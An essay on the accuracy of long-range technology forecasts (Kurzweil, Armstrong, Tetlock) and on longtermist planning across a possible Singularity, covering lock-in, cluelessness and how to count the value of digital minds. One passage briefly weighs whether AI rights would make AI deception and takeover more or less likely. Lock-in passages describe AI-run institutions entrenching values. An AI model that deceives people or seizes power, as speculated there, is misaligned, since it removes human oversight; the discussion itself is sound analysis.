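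By "essentially correct" Kurzweil means that a prediction is likely to come true within a few years of its date. He argues that the book organised its predictions by decade, so a delay of two or three years shouldn't count as a failure. He forecast, for example, that a top supercomputer would perform 20 petaflops, or 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by 2009. A critic called this "wildly, laughably wrong", since the fastest machine in late 2010 reached only about an eighth of that speed. But if speed doubles every year, the fastest machine would reach 20 petaflops three years later, in late 2013, about four years late. (IBM expected Sequoia to do it in 2012.) The critic's description and "four years late" are both accurate, because exponential growth can close a large gap in speed within a few years. Which error matters depends on whether someone needs the machine in 2009 or wants to know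 roughly when it will come.

Kurzweil extends this reasoning to his bet. In a film he made, a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. Kurzweil says he would lose the money to Kapor, but his vision of the future would be essentially correct, because his critics think he is wrong by decades or centuries. This is a reasonable way to compare two broad views. But scoring predictions this way requires a limit, set in advance, on how late they can come true, because otherwise a forecaster can always ask for more time.

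His marking also relies on generous readings. He had predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct partly because people carry phones in their pockets and clip music players to their sleeves. He counts nearly a dozen computers "on and around" a typical body by including the printer on the desk. His claim that most portable computers had no keyboard in 2009 holds only if cameras and music players count as portable computers. He also marks as correct a prediction that databases would hold lifetime patient records, while citing a survey in which 38 percent of American office doctors used even partial electronic records. He explains that the prediction didn't claim such records would be common, but on that reading very little had to happen for it to come true.

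### What the volunteers found

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, wanted graders with less at stake. His *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that volunteers rated 172 predictions for 2009 from the same book on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine of the volunteers were recruited directly, and a second group worked through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

| Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
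|---|---|---|---|
| Nine direct volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |

Even if every undecided verdict had been counted as correct, Kurzweil would have scored 54 percent with one group and 43 percent with the other, far below the 86 percent he gave himself. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself.

Readers disputed this in the comments. Some suspected that the volunteers didn't know about the latest products, which would lower Kurzweil's score. One proposed a good check: show the graders Kurzweil's reasons for marking a prediction correct and see how many changed their minds. Others pointed out that the score depends on how the text is divided into predictions. Kurzweil had written that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional.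 As one prediction, that is wrong. Armstrong's list split it in two, and a grader marked the first half false and the second half true. Adding more true statements like the one about local roads could raise any forecaster's score.

The opposite problem arises when predictions depend on one another, so that if three depend on a fourth, a single mistake produces four failures. Armstrong thought that even 30 percent was much better than chance, but it is unclear what score chance would give for predictions this varied. It would be more useful to compare Kurzweil's score with that of an ordinary well-informed person writing in 1999, but nobody had asked such a person for predictions.

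In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12 percent as true, 12 percent as weakly true, 10 percent as undecided, 15 percent as weakly false and 52 percent as false. His predictions about virtual reality fared worst. He had expected phone calls to include three-dimensional images so convincing that they could fool people about who was in the room.

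So his success rate was at best 42 percent at ten years and 24 percent at twenty. These two figures are weak evidence of how fast his accuracy declines as he predicts further ahead, because the predictions also differed in difficulty. Some of the misses may be early rather than wrong, and a third grading in 2029 could distinguish the two.

### Computing, biology and society

A reader who commented on Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Kurzweil had expected chips made of carbon nanotubes in 2019, but silicon still dominated. Speech recognition and translation software arrived more or less on time, and the commenter doubted that anyone in 1999 could have predicted this by extrapolating from the performance of the translation programs of the day.

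The claims in his first chapter fit part of this pattern. He was nearly right about supercomputers, may well be right about conversation, and was wrong about drugs and brains. His 1980s prediction that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998 came true in 1997. But he was badly wrong about personal computers, so his success does not extend to all of computing. He seems to do best when one quantity, such as the speed of the largest machine, largely determines the outcome.

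Progress in biology is rarely exponential. Kurzweil argues that medicine became an information technology once researchers could read the genome, so it should now improve exponentially. He was right that sequencing quickly became cheaper, but a drug also has to reach the right cells, work in people as it does in mice, and prove safe over years of trials. Cheaper sequencing does not by itself speed up any of these steps.

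Kurzweil's predictions about society are the hardest to judge. The 2019 volunteers rated as his most accurate the statement that a human underclass would still be an issue, which is a prediction of no change. Kurzweil claims credit for foreseeing, in his first book, that decentralised communication would sweep away the Soviet Union. In the passages he reprints, he wrote that Soviet leaders had to choose between giving their engineers modern computers and losing control of information, or refusing and falling behind. This was perceptive, but he also wrote that computers might lead either to a flowering of individual expression or to efficient totalitarian control, depending on who controlled the technology, so his prediction was consistent with either outcome or anything in between.

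### Why old forecasts are hard to learn from

Kurzweil's record is unusual mainly because people have examined it. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence of how accurate forecasts made at least ten years ahead had been. He reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he learned little of value, even after commissioning a new study.

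Vague wording was one obstacle to scoring old forecasts. One forecast from 1964 was that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4 percent too high. Von Foerster's doomsday formula gives 6.9 billion for the same year.

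The forecasters he studied also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if she gave each a 50 percent chance, but badly overconfident if she gave each 90 percent. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his 147 predictions, so even if everyone agreed on how many came true, we wouldn't know how far to trust the next one.

Most of the forecasts had no baseline for comparison, such as a simple extension of the existing trend, and the forecasters had little reason to care about accuracy because nobody planned to check. The Kurzweil–Kapor bet avoids several of these faults because it has a fixed date, agreed rules and a stake on each side, but it is only one prediction.

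### Nuclear weapons and borders

Muehlhauser hoped for better evidence from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had been collecting experts' forecasts since the 1980s. That evidence appeared four years later in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), which scored probabilities that people had given in 1988 and 1997 for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to declare that they had nuclear weapons and back the declaration with a verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they also estimated how likely national borders were to change.

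In a follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), the same researchers measured how well the forecasters distinguished events from non-events. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen event had received a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
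| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The specialists did almost as well at 25 years as at five. On average they gave India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three countries that later declared a bomb, chances of 71 to 75 percent, while the generalists gave them little more than 50. Being a specialist didn't help with borders, where causes vary from one dispute to the next. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that expertise is most useful when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them.

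The evidence for these results is thin. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, a crude measure of expertise, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think. The nuclear scores also depend heavily on those three countries. The specialists gave Iran a 52 percent chance of building a bomb, and Tetlock and colleagues accept that if it had done so and its neighbours had followed, the specialists' advantage would have disappeared.

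They had also chosen slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Each type of event had to be uncommon, with a rate of change between 5 and 25 percent over 25 years. Forecasting can evidently work a generation ahead when the world changes slowly and terms such as "nuclear-armed state" keep their meaning, but both conditions could fail in a Singularity.

### Has it already begun?

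Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that humanity had already passed the event horizon. This is hard to check, partly because someone crossing a black hole's event horizon might notice nothing special at the time. Whether he is right also depends on which definition of the Singularity one uses. Vinge defined it as starting with greater-than-human intelligence, which hasn't clearly arrived. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says people and machines begin to merge when machines pass the Turing test, which a lenient judge might say they have, but he still dates the Singularity itself to 2045.

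Other forecasters think the threshold is a long way off. Estimates published in 2026 for human-level AI range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond. Forecasts also varied widely in 2006, when organisers polled AI experts at a Dartmouth conference on when a computer would pass the Turing test. According to Kurzweil, the two most popular answers were 25 and 50 years away.

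Some of the spread comes from definitions, since a machine that passes for human in conversation may arrive long before one that can do every job. Much of the rest could come from fairly small differences of opinion. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

Someone who gives human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving each year should expect even odds of it by 2033. At 2 percent a year, the date is 2061. The dates are 28 years apart, though the two estimates for the coming year differ by only 8 percentage points. Five years without human-level AI wouldn't give either person much reason to concede, because that outcome has a 59 percent chance on the faster view and a 90 percent chance on the slower one.

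The people who know the most about a subject can also disagree the most. When Tetlock's forecasters considered whether India would declare that it had a nuclear bomb, the specialists' answers varied more than the generalists' (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points against 14), but their average was much closer to the truth. One country is limited evidence, but it is enough to show that experts who disagree may still have useful information.

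Ordinary uncertainty therefore explains the spread of dates better than a prediction horizon does. If there were a horizon, accuracy would fall to the level of guessing at some distance, as it does for weather forecasts after a few weeks. The border forecasts fell from 0.86 to 0.75 over twenty years, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Vinge's opaque wall is supposed to hide the world after superhuman intelligence arrives, so none of the forecasts that have come due could test it. Kurzweil's failed predictions about weight-loss drugs and virtual reality were all for years before that arrival.

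## Planning for the far future across the threshold

People who hope to improve the far future have to decide now how much they can predict beyond Vinge's opaque wall. They include longtermists, who think we should make most important decisions mainly on the basis of their possible effects on the very long run. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, the importance of the future grows faster than our ability to predict our effects on it shrinks. Beyond a complete prediction horizon, we could not predict those effects at all.

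### What drops out at a horizon

Let T be the date of the transition. The expected value of an action A is

EV(A) = N(A) + Σ P(o | A) × v(o),

where N(A) is the value of its effects before T, and the sum covers every possible outcome o after T, weighted by its probability if we do A. The difference between A and an alternative B is then

EV(A) − EV(B) = N(A) − N(B) + Σ [P(o | A) − P(o | B)] × v(o).

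If nothing we do now changes the probability of any outcome after T, every bracket in the sum is zero. The value of the world after T then cancels, however large it is, leaving only the effects before T.

Suppose a city can build a hospital worth 50 units before T or a flood barrier worth 40. After T, the world is equally likely to be worth a million units or nothing, whatever the city does. The expected totals are 500,050 for the hospital and 500,040 for the barrier, so the hospital is better by 10 units. But if the barrier raised the chance of the million-unit world by one in 50,000, its expected total would rise by 20 units and it would be the better choice. The argument therefore holds only if the city's choice doesn't change the probabilities, or changes them by an extremely small amount compared with what is at stake.

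Planning for the far future also concerns what people can influence, which can differ from what they can predict. Astronomers can forecast that the Sun will eventually make the Earth too hot for complex life, but choosing between a hospital and a barrier doesn't affect that, so the forecast gives no reason to prefer either. Conversely, someone might know that a vaccine stockpile makes human survival more likely without knowing how the survivors' descendants will live.

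Tarsney makes a similar distinction. What he calls the control challenge is that we could not improve the far future even if we knew the odds of every result of every action. The epistemic challenge is that some of our possible actions would improve it, but we can't tell which. He finds the second more plausible, because a person who knew all the odds could write a book of instructions for the most influential people alive and include enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince them to follow it.

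### How long an effect lasts

Few people would claim that every effect of our actions vanishes at T. Suppose an effect survives the transition with probability p, and something then wipes it out at a constant yearly rate r. Its chance of still existing t years after T is p × e^(−rt). Adding this up over all future years gives an expected duration of p/r years after T.

If p is 0.01 and r is 0.0001, the expected duration is 100 years. This figure averages a 99 percent chance that the effect does not last beyond T and a 1 percent chance that it lasts 10,000 years on average. A project certain to produce the same yearly benefit for 30 years and then stop would be worth less in expectation but would almost always do more good.

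An effect can also stop mattering because the same thing would have happened anyway. Suppose later governments would repeal a reform at a rate of one in 10,000 a year, and if we didn't enact it, others would do so at a rate of one in 100 a year. Either event ends the difference we make, so r is the sum of the two rates, 0.0101, and the expected duration falls from 10,000 years to about 99.

Uncertainty about r makes long-term projects look better. If r is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001, the expected duration is 0.01 × (100 + 10,000)/2, or about 50 years. Using the average of the two rates in the formula would give only two years. Nearly all of the 50 years comes from the possibility that the world after T is very stable.

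### A million dollars for the year 3022

Tarsney used a model of this kind to compare two ways of spending $1 million. The first, a public health programme in a poor country, would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of healthy life. The second aims to reduce the risk of human extinction, and Tarsney counted its benefits only from the year 3022, a thousand years after he wrote.

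To estimate p, here the increase in the chance that civilisation exists in 3022, he assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years, they could raise that chance by at least one percentage point. That would take about 10¹⁶ hours of work. The $1 million grant buys about 20,000 hours, so its proportional share of that increase gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this much too pessimistic, since the earliest efforts should achieve the most, but he wants assumptions unfavourable to longtermism.

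In one version of the model, people never leave the Solar System and produce 6 billion QALYs a year for up to 500 million years. The grant is then worth p × 6 billion / r, or 0.00012/r QALYs. It beats the health programme only if r is below about 0.000000012, or one in 80 million a year.

In the other version, people spread to other stars in every direction at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, and the integral of t³ × e^(−rt) is 6/r⁴. Over a wide range of r, dividing r by ten therefore multiplies the grant's value by ten thousand, and the grant is worth more than the health programme if r is below 0.000135. The table gives the grant's value as a multiple of the health programme's.

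| Yearly rate of loss, r | People stay in the Solar System | People settle the stars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 0.000001 | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 0.00000001 | 1.2 | 450 billion |

Tarsney does not know which row or column is right, and he thinks no one should be too sure. Suppose we give settlement of the stars a one in a thousand chance and, if settlement happens, give r a one in a thousand chance of being as low as 0.000001. The grant is then worth at least 47 times as much as the health programme. But the chance that both conditions hold and the grant makes the difference is about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Tarsney concludes that longtermism survives his challenge if we are willing to act on such tiny chances of astronomical gains. He is uneasy about that willingness, which critics call fanaticism.

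One of Tarsney's reviewers suggested that the chance of the most ambitious kinds of settlement might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which would make them irrelevant. Tarsney calls this overconfident, and anyone who thinks we can't see past the Singularity should agree, because someone who knows nothing about what superhuman minds will do can't be almost certain that they won't attempt such settlement. In an expected value calculation, ignorance about the far future can therefore be a reason to take it into account, though it is often treated as a reason to ignore it.

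The model contains little about the Singularity itself. If Vinge or Kurzweil is right about the timing, the Singularity falls well inside the first thousand years, so p has to capture all its possible effects on our efforts. Tarsney's one percentage point may be a safe guess about ordinary centuries. But as Bostrom pointed out in 1998, nobody can steer the outcome if the strong claim is true. In that case, p is zero and the grant is worthless.

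### Lock-in

Tarsney expects reforms of values and institutions to fade faster than a reduction in extinction risk, because later generations can easily undo them. Some researchers think advanced AI could change this by letting people fix a set of values or an institution for a very long time, in which case the transition would make the future more predictable. Bostrom's track hypothesis also relies on this possibility. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AI could preserve a detailed set of values, and run institutions that pursue them, for millions of years or longer.

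William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe several ways this could happen in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Even a dictator today needs soldiers and officials, who may desert him, but an automated army would not desert. Scriptures and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy them exactly, and a regime could copy its AI officials in the same way. Two countries might have machines enforce a treaty forever, even if both came to regret it. A world government would have no rivals to overthrow it.

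Exact copying can make a regime's founding values last much longer. Suppose the regime stores them in a file that has a 1 percent chance of corruption each year. With one copy, the values last about a century on average. If the regime keeps three copies, compares them every year and restores any that differs from the majority, the values are lost only when at least two copies fail in the same year. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about one in 3,400 each year. With nine copies, at least five would have to fail in the same year, which would happen about once in 82 million years. This is about as durable as Tarsney's stay-at-home civilisation has to be.

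These figures assume that the copies fail independently. If a war, a coup or a fault in the program that compares them has a one in 10,000 chance each year of changing all nine at once, r can't fall below 0.0001, however many copies the regime makes. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe competitive pressures that could erode values, since the countries most willing to cut corners on safety or ethics may grow fastest. Lock-in is therefore more likely if one power has already won, or if rivals can't conquer one another. They think rivals in different star systems could be in that position, because settled systems appear easier to defend than to attack.

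Holden Karnofsky relies on lock-in to argue that this century could shape the next billions of years, but he names it as one of the argument's two weakest points in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Perfect lock-in would stop uncertainty from growing after the transition, but it would not remove today's uncertainty about what gets locked in. If ten coalitions are equally likely to win control during the transition, a forecaster today has a one in ten chance of naming the rulers of 2200. Lock-in would keep her chance of naming the rulers a million years later at one in ten, instead of letting it fall. It would also give people today a way to have lasting influence. If a campaign raised one coalition's chance of winning from 10 to 11 percent, p would be 0.01, as in the example above, and r could be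 tiny.

Preserving a text doesn't ensure that it will always be applied the same way, however. A constitution's rule that every person has one vote might survive unchanged for a million years, while the minds it governs learn to merge and divide. Someone would have to rule on who counts as a person, and that ruling could matter more than the rule's wording. Copying an AI judge along with the constitution would help, because the judge would answer the same question the same way each time. But its makers could not have tested it on questions they had never imagined.

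### Cluelessness

A planner who knows that the effects of her actions will last still has to know whether they are good. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves imagines helping an old lady across the road. The delay this causes slightly alters other people's movements. Some of them conceive different children as a result, and the differences spread through all later generations.

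The good and bad effects almost certainly don't cancel. If an action has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total is typically about 100 units from zero, and the distance grows with the number of effects. So we have hardly any idea whether helping the old lady will turn out better than walking past.

Greaves argues that this needn't trouble us, because the unforeseeable effects cancel in expectation. Helping her might lead to the birth of a dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might walking past, and we have no reason to think either is more likely to. In an ordinary case like this, we can choose by the effects we foresee.

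Her more serious problem, complex cluelessness, arises when we have real reasons to expect large long-term effects in both directions and don't know how to weigh those reasons. Her example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. These arguments differ in kind, so they lack the symmetry between helping and walking past that would justify treating them as equal.

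Choices about the Singularity often have this structure. In a paper for Forethought, for example, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider giving AI systems legal rights. More freedom for AI might speed up a gradual loss of human control or make a deliberate takeover easier. But it might also remove some of the systems' reasons to deceive us and seize power, since they could pursue their goals openly. Both arguments are plausible, and neither is quantified.

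Greaves explores the idea that in such cases we should keep a whole set of reasonable probabilities instead of settling on one. Suppose a law on AI rights would bring 10 units of benefit before T, and a good outcome after T is worth 100,000 units. Reasonable estimates of how much the law changes the chance of a good outcome range from −1 to +2 percentage points. The law's total value then lies between −990 and +2,010 units, so we can't say whether it is better than doing nothing.

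On a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless another is better by every reasonable estimate, so we may pass the law or not. On a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other is better by any reasonable estimate, which here forbids both passing the law and not passing it. That can't guide anyone, since we have to do one or the other. The liberal rule is more sensible but gives no guidance either.

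If the horizon is complete, the value after T cancels out, and the government should pass the law for the 10 units of benefit before T. Under complex cluelessness, the value after T ranges from a large loss to a large gain, so 10 units are too few to settle whether to pass it. Someone who gives up on predicting the far future therefore can't assume that she may go back to doing good in the short term.

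Greaves mentions a sceptical reply, that a rational person just settles on some probabilities and acts on them. If a government settled on a best estimate of +0.5 points, the law would be worth 510 units and the government should go ahead with it. But two equally careful governments could then choose opposite policies because of a difference in their estimates that neither could defend.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note on Greaves's paper, argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. If so, the argument from symmetry would not protect even everyday choices from cluelessness. That seems too strong in the old lady case, because each story in which helping her leads to disaster has a matching story in which ignoring her does. But the boundary between simple and complex cases may well be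 blurred. A small donation to an AI company looks more like the old lady case if the donor knows nothing about the industry and more like the bednets case if the donor knows a lot.

Tarsney raises a doubt even about extinction, which might seem to be the clear case because survival is usually better. A civilisation might last for millions of years while its politics and morals shifted between good and terrible, making the expected value of its survival close to zero. He replies that the good and the bad would have to balance almost exactly, which would be an unlikely coincidence. This is a good answer if we must have a single estimate. If we keep a range of estimates, the doubt remains without any coincidence, because the range only has to include some values below zero.

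### Choosing a unit

All these calculations treat v(o), the value of an outcome, as a definite number. Longtermists usually get it by adding up lives or welfare, which is possible only if there are separate individuals to count. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what counts as death for a digital being that can branch into copies and be restored from a stored file, and how we should combine the interests of thousands of almost identical minds.

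The total number of lives is the least robust unit because, like life expectancy, it requires a rule for what happens when someone is copied. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) avoid that problem, since a year of experience has the same value no matter which earlier person it continues. For minds that run fast, we can count the years they experience instead of calendar years.

The total is still ambiguous when minds overlap, as with a shared headache, or when several machines run identical copies of one mind. Suppose a company runs each of its digital employees on three synchronized machines to guard against hardware faults, as the regime did to protect its values. If each machine produces its own experience, the company has tripled its staff's welfare. When it buys more reliable machines and switches off the spares, two thirds of that welfare disappears without any employee noticing.

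The table compares three futures for one year. The best hour of experience scores 1, an hour worth nothing to the mind that has it scores 0, and an hour of misery scores below 0.

| Future | Average score | Total life years, counting every copy | Total life years, counting identical copies once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion separate minds | 0.8 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| 4 billion contented minds, each running in five identical copies | 0.9 | 18 billion | 3.6 billion |
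| 4 billion miserable minds, each running in five identical copies | −0.5 | −10 billion | −2 billion |

Which of the first two futures ranks higher depends on how we count copies, but the third ranks last either way, because misery is bad however many copies we count. A planner can therefore aim to prevent miserable futures without deciding how to count minds, though she would need to decide that before choosing how much to spend.

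The average score avoids the counting problem in this example, because making five copies of everyone multiplies the total and the number of hours by the same factor. But it ignores size, so settling a billion stars wouldn't raise the score unless it made the average hour better. And a future with no minds has no average, so this unit can't be used to compare survival with extinction, which is the comparison Tarsney's grant depends on.

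We can often tell from behaviour whether a being got what it wanted, which may make preferences easier to count than experiences. But adding up satisfied preferences has a worse fault, because people will be able to choose what the minds they build want. An engineer could create a mind with a billion trivial wishes, such as for each grain of sand on a beach to stay where it is, and satisfy nearly all of them without effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the more realistic possibility that companies will train AI to prefer servitude. One could instead give each mind equal weight however many wishes it has, but that means counting minds again.

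Physical resources are the easiest thing to measure. Tarsney assumes that value is proportional to the resources a civilisation controls, and stars can be counted whatever happens to persons. It is much harder to estimate how much value each star would support. In his cautious scenario, a star supports 300 million people living much as we do. In another, which he takes from Bostrom, machines around the star use its energy to run the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives, about 30 million billion times as many. Even if there were only a one in a billion chance that such minds have experiences, the expected number of happy lives would still be 10^16 per star. Tarsney notes that we may be reluctant to weight uncertainty about whose interests matter by probability, as we would uncertainty about the weather.

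Experienced time weighted by its quality seems the most useful of these units, provided that planners state how they count copies and overlapping minds and check whether a different counting rule would reverse the result. If it would, the comparison depends on a moral choice that better forecasting can't settle.

Lock-in could force that choice early. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a rule of "one AI instance, one vote", which gives an advantage to minds that copy themselves. A constitution stored in nine copies would preserve that rule as faithfully as any other. Its founders could leave the rule open to amendment, but they would still have to decide who could vote on the amendments.
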